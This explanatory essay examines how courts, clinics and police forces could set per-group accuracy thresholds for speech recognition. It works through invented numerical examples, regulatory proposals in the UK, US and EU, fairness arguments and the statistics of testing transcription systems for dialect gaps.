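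Software alone is very unlikely to pass. The leading recognizer's error rate of 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech is ten to twenty-four times the 0.5% that the Crown Court standard allows. WER counts some harmless differences as errors, so the real gap is smaller, but a person will almost certainly need to correct the software's draft to get close to 99.5%. The study should therefore report accuracy before and after correction, and how long the correction took, because a single final score would not show how much of the accuracy came from the software and how much from the person correcting it.

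It should also report both scores by speaker group. In New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026), Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, asks that the research assess fairness as well as accuracy. In its announcement, the ministry promises neither a breakdown by group nor a comparison with the current suppliers on the same recordings. Without that comparison, it will be unclear whether a gap between groups is new or already existed with human transcribers.

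Before any wider use, the courts service says it will set up ways for parties to identify, challenge and correct errors. A challenge is hard to win without the audio, and in the March debate Richards was wary of releasing recordings because of their sensitivity. The Labour MP Andy Slaughter noted that magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, have no recordings. A bill then before Parliament would change that.

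The next contract is the most practical opportunity to change the standard. The Ministry of Justice's early notice to suppliers, *Court Reporting and Transcription* (2025), values it at £20.4 million before tax. Moore wanted the contract to include public access to transcripts. The ministry could also add the speaker's dialect or first language to the categories in suppliers' quality reports, with safeguards for the personal data.

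### A proposed American inquiry

In March 2026 Senator Roger Wicker introduced the *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would set up a task force to report on speech recognition in state and federal courts, including whether the software alters the words of people who have an accent, a dialect, a speech impediment or an unusual way of speaking.

Every recognizer alters what some people say, and so does every court reporter, so the answer to that question is already yes. It would be more useful to ask how much more often the software does so for these speakers than for others, and how it compares with the reporter it would replace. The bill's wording allows the task force to investigate this but doesn't require it.

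The membership rules could also limit the inquiry. Eleven of the fifteen members would come from outside the federal government, and none of those could work for or take money from an AI company. One would have to belong to a professional association that specializes in making court records, and some of these associations, including NCRA, have an interest in the outcome. Every member would need expertise in how courts make records or in the technology courts use to make them, so a linguist who studies AAE would not qualify on that basis alone.

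Other parts of the bill are more promising. The task force would consider whether transcripts should carry a label showing that AI produced them, and whether the file should record the tool and its version. With that record, if researchers later found that a version did badly on one dialect, a court could identify the transcripts made with it.

The bill is not known to have progressed since March, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. If it passed, the Attorney General would have 60 days to set up the task force, which would have 18 months to report. Software tested at the start would probably be out of date by then.

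### Clinics and police forces

Health and police authorities rely on people to check the output of speech recognition, mostly without setting a minimum accuracy score. In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England expects organizations to assess the clinical risks before they use a product, and clinicians to review the notes it writes. Not setting a minimum score makes sense for notes, because a word-by-word score is a poor guide to clinical harm, as the two eye doctors' ratings showed. But it leaves each hospital to decide how many critical errors are too many, and a hospital that doesn't count errors by patient group can't tell whether its clinicians catch them equally well for everyone.

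Harrington and colleagues cite the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, among the institutions that require a person to check AI output. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the defense can also challenge errors in an interview transcript after police type it. The witness added that lawyers in court may use only 20 or 30 minutes of an interview that lasted hours.

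The defense check is valuable because the suspect knows what they said, but it depends on a lawyer having time to compare the transcript with hours of audio and on someone asking the suspect about passages that look normal. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, Harrington told Parliament that AI might have a place in transcribing better recordings, such as suspect interviews, but only within a carefully managed procedure based on scientific evidence.

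### The EU's accuracy duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The law sets no percentage. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. A developer could try to argue that figures by group are not appropriate for its product, but none of the other rules described here requires them.

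Whether a transcription tool is high-risk under the Act depends on what people use it for. The high-risk list includes systems that assess job candidates, evaluate the reliability of evidence for the police, or help judges interpret facts. The Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, and a supplier could reasonably argue that software that types up a meeting does only that. The argument is much weaker for a product that also scores an applicant's answers or summarizes a witness's evidence for a judge, because a misheard word can then directly affect a judgment about the speaker.

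In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as some medical devices. Until then, a court or hospital that wants accuracy figures by speaker group has to ask for them in its contract.

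## How an accuracy threshold should be set

Suppose a court buys speech recognition software with a WER of 4% for nine-tenths of the speech it hears. The other tenth comes from speakers of one dialect, and for them the WER is 14%. The average is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%

The software meets a "95% accurate" rule, though speakers of the dialect get nearly three times as many errors as the rule seems to allow. If the dialect made up only 2% of the speech, its WER could be 54% and the average would still be 5%. The existing standards for court reporters, trial transcripts and captions all allow such gaps.

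### Five rules and two systems

An institution could judge a system by any of these rules. The limits are invented.

- Overall average: the WER over all speech is at most 5%.
- Cap on the gap: the WERs of any two groups differ by at most 5 points.
- Group floor: every group separately has a WER of at most 10% and at most 0.10 critical errors per 1,000 words.
- No worse than now: no group gets more errors than it does under the present process.
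- Limit on expected harm: the number of errors of each type, multiplied by the cost of one such error, adds up to at most 140 units per 1,000 words.

Suppose a police force that uses typists to transcribe interviews has to choose between two automatic systems. A tenth of the speech comes from speakers of a minority dialect. These figures are also invented, and they favour the software because only one error in 300 to 800 is critical.

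| | WER, majority | WER, minority | Critical errors per 1,000 words, majority | Critical errors per 1,000 words, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 12% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| System B | 6% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Typists | 5% | 15% | 0.07 | 0.50 |

For the harm limit, let an ordinary error cost 1 unit and a critical error 1,000:

harm per 1,000 words = ordinary errors × 1 + critical errors × 1,000

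Averaged over all speakers, System A makes about 48 ordinary errors and 0.085 critical errors per 1,000 words, while System B makes about 62 and 0.082. If each critical error counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, the weighted totals are about 133 for System A and 144 for System B.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average WER of at most 5% | 4.8%, passes | 6.2%, fails |
| Gap of at most 5 points | 8 points, fails | 2 points, passes |
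| Group floor | Fails for the minority | Passes |
| No worse than the typists | Passes | Fails for the majority |
| Harm of at most 140 units | 133, passes | 144, fails |

A passes three of the rules and B passes the other two, so the choice of rule decides which system the force buys. To see what each choice means for a suspect, take an interview of 6,000 words, a little over half an hour of speech. If critical errors occur at random, the chance of at least one is

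1 − e^(−6 × critical errors per 1,000 words)

| Chance of at least one critical error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority speaker | 26% | 38% |
| Minority speaker | 91% | 45% |

Under A, a minority speaker can expect a critical error in nearly every interview, but B would affect more interviews overall. In 1,000 interviews, 100 of them with minority speakers, A would produce about 324 transcripts with a critical error and B about 388. Switching from A to B would spare 46 minority speakers but affect 110 more majority speakers. B would still produce slightly fewer critical errors in total (492 against 510), because A's errors are concentrated in minority interviews, which average 2.4 each. A force that wanted the fewest affected interviews would choose A, so the case for a group floor can't be based on totals.

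B fails the comparison with the typists because majority speakers would get one more error per hundred words, even though it nearly halves the errors for minority speakers. A passes, although it leaves minority speakers with three times the majority's error rate. Used alone, the rule therefore preserves the existing gap, and any system would pass where there is currently no transcript. The rule is more useful as a second check, to show who would lose from a change.

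### The argument for a group floor

The argument has four premises.

1. A court, clinic or police force uses a transcript to decide something about a particular person, and that person suffers from the errors in it.
2. Each use has a rate of critical errors above which nobody should rely on the transcript. That limit depends on the use, not on who is speaking.
3. A person's dialect or accent is not a good reason to accept a less accurate record of what they said.
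4. The institution can find out each group's error rate, and it has an alternative if the rate is too high.

If all four are true, the institution should rely on a system's transcripts of a group only when that group's own error rate is within the limit. In the example, this rules out System A for minority speakers but not for other speakers.

An accurate transcript of one suspect doesn't help another whose transcript is wrong, so high average accuracy can't justify the errors in a single case. This argument is weaker when an institution uses speech in bulk, for example to count the topics of 10,000 helpline calls. Errors can cancel out in those counts, but a system that often misheard one group would still undercount that group's complaints.

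A consistency test supports applying the same limit to every speaker. The force can ask whether it would buy a system that had a WER of 12% and 0.40 critical errors per 1,000 words for everybody. If it would refuse, it needs a reason to accept those figures for a tenth of the people it interviews. The group's small size makes the problem easy to overlook, but it doesn't reduce the risk to each person in it.

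The idea that people with a dialect could "just speak clearly" is a weak reason to accept more errors in transcribing their speech. Choi and Choi (2025) argue in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, a philosophical analysis, that most people can't change how they speak without significant personal sacrifice, because speech is tied to identity and community. They also argue that asking people to do so echoes older demands that marginalized communities give up their ways of speaking to take part in public life. In a police interview, a witness who is busy imitating another dialect may also describe events less exactly.

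Choi and Choi also explain why a gap in accuracy can be a moral wrong even if nobody intended it. "Discriminate" can neutrally mean sorting things into categories, as every recognizer does when it maps sounds to words, or it can mean treating some people as less worthy than others. They argue that a recognizer discriminates in the harmful sense when its errors fall systematically on people whom society already disadvantages. Their example is a system that is consistently 95% accurate for standard dialects and 70% accurate for AAE, so that AAE speakers in effect get the message that their voices matter less. They draw on the philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, in which a new decision adds harm to an earlier wrong.

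The disrespect argument is persuasive for a 25-point gap that lasts for years, but it doesn't set a threshold. Choi and Choi don't say whether a gap between 95% and 91% accuracy would also be disrespectful, and a developer working hard to close a gap seems less open to the charge than one who ignores it. The argument for an accuracy floor needs only the weaker claim that dialect doesn't justify a worse record. Disrespect helps explain why buying a system is worse when the institution knows about the gap.

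A group floor is a sufficientarian rule, meaning that it treats justice as requiring that everyone has enough rather than the same amount. It therefore permits a gap between two groups that both meet the floor. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) proposes the same kind of rule for AI systems in general, under the name "minimum rate constraints". Prioritarians, who hold that benefits to the worse off matter more, would want a further step. Among the systems that meet the floor, the institution could choose the one with the lowest error rate for its worst-served group, and use the overall average only to break ties.

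Even then, one group may have to work harder than another to get equally accurate final text. Choi and Choi compare two people who both order a pizza through a voice assistant, one in 30 seconds and the other after three minutes of repeating themselves. They estimate that AAE speakers could lose two or three minutes in a five-minute customer service call. That estimate assumes about a dozen extra corrections at 10 to 15 seconds each, and was not measured. A tester should therefore score what the software writes before the speaker corrects it, and record how long each group takes to finish.

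### Objections

Speaker groups are crude categories, so setting a minimum accuracy for each one may protect people less than it appears to. Teleki and colleagues point out that identities are neither discrete nor constant, and that a person's voice changes with age, illness and who they are with. Cunningham and colleagues note that African American English itself varies by gender, region and generation. Herron and colleagues describe a test set with an even cruder grouping, a single "Asian" dialect category for speakers from both South and East Asia. A system could meet the minimum for that category while failing everyone from one country.

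Outside speech recognition, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) found that models that are fair between broad groups are generally not fair between the smaller groups within them. On three of four datasets, models that met a fairness rule for each broad trait separately did much worse for combinations of traits.

This is a good reason to use finer groups where there are enough speakers to test them, but not to go back to the average, which is the crudest measure. A rule about individuals could also help, for instance that no more than one speaker in twenty may have a WER above 20%. Such a rule needs no categories, but it would not be enough on its own, because it could be met even if everyone in a group that made up 5% of speakers had a WER above 20%.

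Another objection, and a serious one for the cap on the gap, is that an institution can satisfy a fairness rule by making its service worse. If the supplier of System A added noise to majority speakers' recordings until their WER rose from 4% to 8%, the gap would shrink to four points and A would pass, though nobody would be better off. Five of the seven formal definitions of fairness that Lin and colleagues set out have the same flaw, because they require only that some quantity be equal or nearly equal across groups.

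Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "levelling down" and give an example from American law. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the closure. The city then treated Black and white residents alike, but the Black residents who had sought access still had no public pool.

Making a group's results worse does not help a system meet an accuracy floor, so adding noise would not help A pass. But replacing A with B would also make results worse for majority speakers. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such a loss only if it is causally necessary to improve another group's results. The loss is necessary if the force can run only one system. But if the force can use A for majority speakers and a system that works better for minority speakers, it should do so, because then neither group has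 to lose accuracy.

People also disagree about how bad an error is. In the example, A does less expected harm than B if a critical error is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one, and more if it is 10,000 times as bad. The expected harms are equal at a ratio of about 4,700, and no evidence could show that 4,000 is right and 5,000 is wrong. The harm from an error also depends on how the system is used. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare police who use face recognition to find wanted people in a crowd, where a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest, with officials who use it to check visa compliance, where a missed match can lead to deportation.

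Setting a limit on critical errors requires much less agreement than weighting every error, because raters only have to decide whether each error is critical. They will still disagree about some cases. For example, changing "tryna" to "trying to" may look like tidying to one rater and like a false confession to another, so the panel should include people who speak the dialect and, for police interviews, defense lawyers. That would be new, since according to Cunningham and colleagues, none of the machine learning papers in their review let communities define fairness or lead an audit. Communities can also build the systems themselves. Teleki and colleagues cite Te Hiku Media, which develops speech recognition for and by Māori people.

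Whether a system meets the WER part of the floor also depends on the style of the reference transcript. In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues found that the same machine output had a WER of 9.81% to 17.38% depending on the style, so it could pass or fail a 10% limit. They propose reporting the whole range. A court needs a pass-or-fail result, so its rule should name the style its own transcripts use, and testers should apply that style to every group.

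The most serious practical objection to a floor is that it delays cheap transcripts for people who have none. If A meets the floor for most speakers and fails for a few, a court that holds it back from everyone repeats Jackson's mistake, at least for a while. Mittelstadt and colleagues do accept temporary withholding as a form of pressure. Their example is Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could also hold back a model that works badly for one group. Its customers, unable to buy the model even for the majority, would then have a reason to pay for a better one.

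That tactic suits a commercial product better than a court record. An appellant who needs a transcript this month loses a great deal by waiting, and the wait helps nobody unless the supplier responds. The court would do better to use A where it meets the floor, pay skilled human transcribers where it does not, and set a date to review the arrangement.

If the court can't afford human transcribers, it can still give people A's output, labeled as an unreliable draft, together with the recording. The floor applies only to relying on a transcript, so a draft that a lawyer uses to find the right ten minutes of audio doesn't have to meet the standard for evidence. The label must say that the draft can't be quoted without listening to the audio, because a judge who did that would be relying on it.

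### Where to put the limit

The limit of 0.10 critical errors per 1,000 words was invented, but an institution can derive one from the use. It first decides what chance of a critical error it will tolerate in one document. If that chance is p and the document has L thousand words, the highest acceptable rate is

critical errors per 1,000 words = −ln(1 − p) / L

The tolerances in the table are illustrative. The last column gives the number of words testers would have to check in each group, without finding a critical error, to show that the system is within the limit.

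| Use | Length in words | Tolerated chance of a critical error | Highest rate per 1,000 words | Error-free words needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index for finding passages in an interview recording | 6,000 | 50% | 0.12 | 26,000 |
| Letter about a patient's medicines | 500 | 1% | 0.020 | 149,000 |
| Interview transcript for quoting in court | 6,000 | 5% | 0.0085 | 351,000 |

System B is good enough for the index for both groups, and A only for majority speakers. Neither system comes near the standard for quoting in court, even for the majority. A person would have to correct the output first, so the question becomes how many of the critical errors that person has to catch:

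catch rate needed = 1 − (limit / rate in the draft)

For A, a checker would need to catch 83% of the critical errors in majority speakers' interviews and 98% in minority speakers'. For B, a checker would need to catch 91% in minority speakers' interviews. It would be unwise to assume that a checker would catch 98%, because fewer than half of the reviewers in the pilot that Harrington and colleagues describe corrected the wrong names and pronouns. The floor has to apply to the final transcript, and the institution has to test its checkers as well as its software.

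### What proof costs

The figures for error-free words come from what statisticians call the rule of three. If critical errors occur independently at a rate of r per 1,000 words, the chance of seeing none in N thousand words is e^(−rN). A tester who wants 95% confidence asks how large N must be for that chance to fall to 5%:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = 2.996, or about 3

The test size is therefore three divided by the limit. For a limit of 0.10 critical errors per 1,000 words, that is 30,000 words per group, or about three hours of speech. If the testers do find critical errors, they need more speech to support the same claim.

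| Critical errors found | Words needed per group to support a rate below 0.10 per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

The speech is cheap to collect, but a person has to write the reference transcript. This takes four to ten hours per hour of speech, so at three hours of speech per group, one group would take 12 to 30 hours and six groups 72 to 180. Raters who know each dialect then have to judge the errors. This is affordable for a national court service but not for a single clinic, so hospitals would do better to share one test than to run their own.

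Because errors cluster by speaker, a test needs more words than it would if errors were independent. A sample of 30,000 words from three people provides much less evidence than 1,000 words from each of thirty. For high-stakes uses, testers can count whole interviews instead of words. If none of 60 interviews with different people contains a critical error, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all such interviews would contain one. Clustering within an interview doesn't affect this result, but the test takes about 360,000 words per group.

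The limit also depends on how many of the critical errors the raters notice. If they notice only 70%, finding none in 30,000 words supports a limit of 0.14 per 1,000 words, and a limit of 0.10 requires about 43,000 words with none found.

Good systems can easily fail a test like this. System B's rate for minority speakers is exactly 0.10, which meets the floor, but the system would have only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 words without a critical error. A system with half that rate would have a 22% chance, rising to 46% if the test used 78,000 words and allowed up to three errors. Suppliers who are confident in their software therefore have a reason to pay for longer tests.

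Choosing a confidence level also means deciding who bears the risk of a mistake. At 80% confidence, 16,000 clean words would support the same limit. A court might accept 80% where people would otherwise have no record, and insist on 95% where the system is replacing reporters who do the job well. If a group is too small to supply even 16,000 words, the institution doesn't know whether the system is safe for its members and should treat it as untested for them.

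### Sending recordings to skilled people

If a system meets the minimum accuracy for most speakers but not all, the institution can send the other speakers' recordings to human transcribers. These transcribers have to have passed a test on the speakers' dialect, because court reporters' certificates don't show that they can transcribe it.

Suppose the police force keeps System A for majority speakers and sends all minority speakers' interviews to human transcribers, who make 0.05 critical errors per 1,000 words. The chance of a critical error in a minority speaker's interview falls from 91% to 26%, the same as for majority speakers. For every 1,000 interviews, the force would pay for 240 to 600 hours of transcription, compared with 2,400 to 6,000 hours if people transcribed them all.

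Knowing which recordings to send is difficult. If the force identified only 70 of the 100 minority interviews, about 18 of those 70 would contain a critical error, and so would 27 of the 30 it missed, for a total of 45. System B would produce the same total without any routing. If the force identified fewer than 70, B would be better for minority speakers.

Recognizers usually attach a confidence score to each word, so low-scoring words can be sent to a person for checking. Experiments on other kinds of AI suggest that this may do little for the speakers a recognizer serves worst. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained image and text models on five datasets and withheld the answers with the lowest confidence. Average accuracy on the remaining answers rose on all five, but the worst-served group often gained little,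 and on one dataset its accuracy fell.

On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the answers raised the accuracy of the worst-served group from 65% to 75% and that of the next group from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Jones and colleagues found that an unusually large share of the mistakes in the worst-served groups came with high confidence, so withholding low-confidence answers did not remove them. In one medical example, models had learned to recognize fluid around the lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors use to treat it. They often missed patients without a tube, who most need a diagnosis.

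*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found a similar weakness in systems that pass a question from a small text model to a larger one when the small model is unsure. On one hard set of questions, the small model's confidence barely helped identify the answers that the larger model could correct, in most of the model and language combinations tested. It worked better on an easier task. Neither study tested speech, but a recognizer that writes "He won't be" for "He don't be" could easily be confident in its error, since it has chosen the more common phrase.

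Jones and colleagues found that confidence filters helped every group when the models had been trained to do about equally well for all groups before any withholding. An institution that can't retrain its software can test the filter by measuring what share of each group's critical errors is in the recordings the filter sends to people. It can also send transcribers a random sample of the high-confidence recordings, since the filter would never select them.

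Other methods don't rely on the software's own estimate of its accuracy. Speakers or their lawyers could ask for a free human transcriber, so that no officer has to guess a speaker's dialect, but people who don't know that the software often mishears them won't ask. The force could also run two different recognizers and have a person listen wherever the transcripts differ. This would miss errors that both make, and different systems mostly do badly on the same groups.

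Routing some recordings to human transcribers can also create a new inequality. If software transcripts are ready the same day and human ones take two weeks, speakers of the minority dialect will wait longest for their evidence. Choi and Choi's point about unequal time burdens applies here as much as to voice assistants, so the institution should hire enough transcribers to meet the same deadline for everyone.

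### Uses to refuse

Some uses should wait until a system can meet the threshold, and others, most clearly the transcription of indistinct recordings, may never be suitable. When Harrington and colleagues could not make out a passage, the software usually transcribed it anyway, and otherwise left it out without marking the omission. A careful human transcriber would write "unintelligible". Because the software does not reliably mark speech that is unintelligible, the institution has to decide which recordings are too unclear before anyone reads the output, for example by refusing to run recordings that trained listeners find unclear.

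An institution should also refuse uses that its test did not cover. Harrington and colleagues stress that an evaluation holds only for the system and data tested, and recommend testing on realistic interactions with the people who will use the transcripts. A pass on interview-room recordings would not justify using the software on body-camera footage from a busy street. Lin and colleagues suggest checking such a change by adding the same realistic noise to every group's recordings and seeing whether the gap between groups stays within a limit. If the threshold is a minimum accuracy, the tester would instead check that every group still meets it.

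An organization that refuses to use speech recognition for a group of speakers should name an alternative. If a hospital stops using an ambient scribe for patients with one accent and gives the clinician no extra time to write notes, those patients may get shorter notes or shorter appointments. The hospital should still treat those patients even if it won't use the scribe for them.

### Testing again after an update

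A pass applies only to the version of the software that was tested. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) studied pruning, which removes some of a model's layers so that it needs less computation to run. Their system joined a language model to the largest of three versions of Whisper's encoder, which has 32 layers, and they tested it on the Fair-Speech recordings.

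| | Full system | Two layers removed | Eight layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall WER | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |
| Black speakers | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| Asian speakers | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |

After the first cut, the overall word error rate (WER) fell, but the WER for Black speakers, already the highest, rose. A supplier who looked only at the overall figure would have released the cut-down version as an improvement. A maximum WER of 28% for each group would have prevented that release.

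The rise of 0.9 points is less certain than Kolluri and colleagues' statistics imply, because they treated recordings as independent when many came from the same speaker. The result after eight cuts is much less likely to be due to chance, since the gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The pattern did not hold in every test. With the two smaller encoders, the first cut raised the overall WER by 10.8 and 2.3 points, so the damage was easy to see, and gaps between accents in other recordings did not clearly widen. Retraining part of the system afterward lowered every group's WER, but it helped the groups that were already doing well more than the others. Kolluri and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing a compressed model treat the worst group's error rate as a separate criterion.

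A buyer may never learn that a supplier has pruned or replaced a model, especially if the software runs on the supplier's computers. The contract should therefore fix the version and require notice of any change. A new version should not be used until it has met the floor for every group. Re-testing costs less than the first test, because the recordings and reference transcripts already exist and raters only have to judge the passages that the new version transcribes differently. Running both versions on the same recordings also makes small changes easier to detect than two separate tests would.

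Repeated testing has its own risk. A system whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a 95% test by luck. If a supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The buyer can guard against this by keeping the recordings private and limiting how often a supplier may try again. If a version passes after earlier failures, the buyer can also test it on recordings from new speakers.
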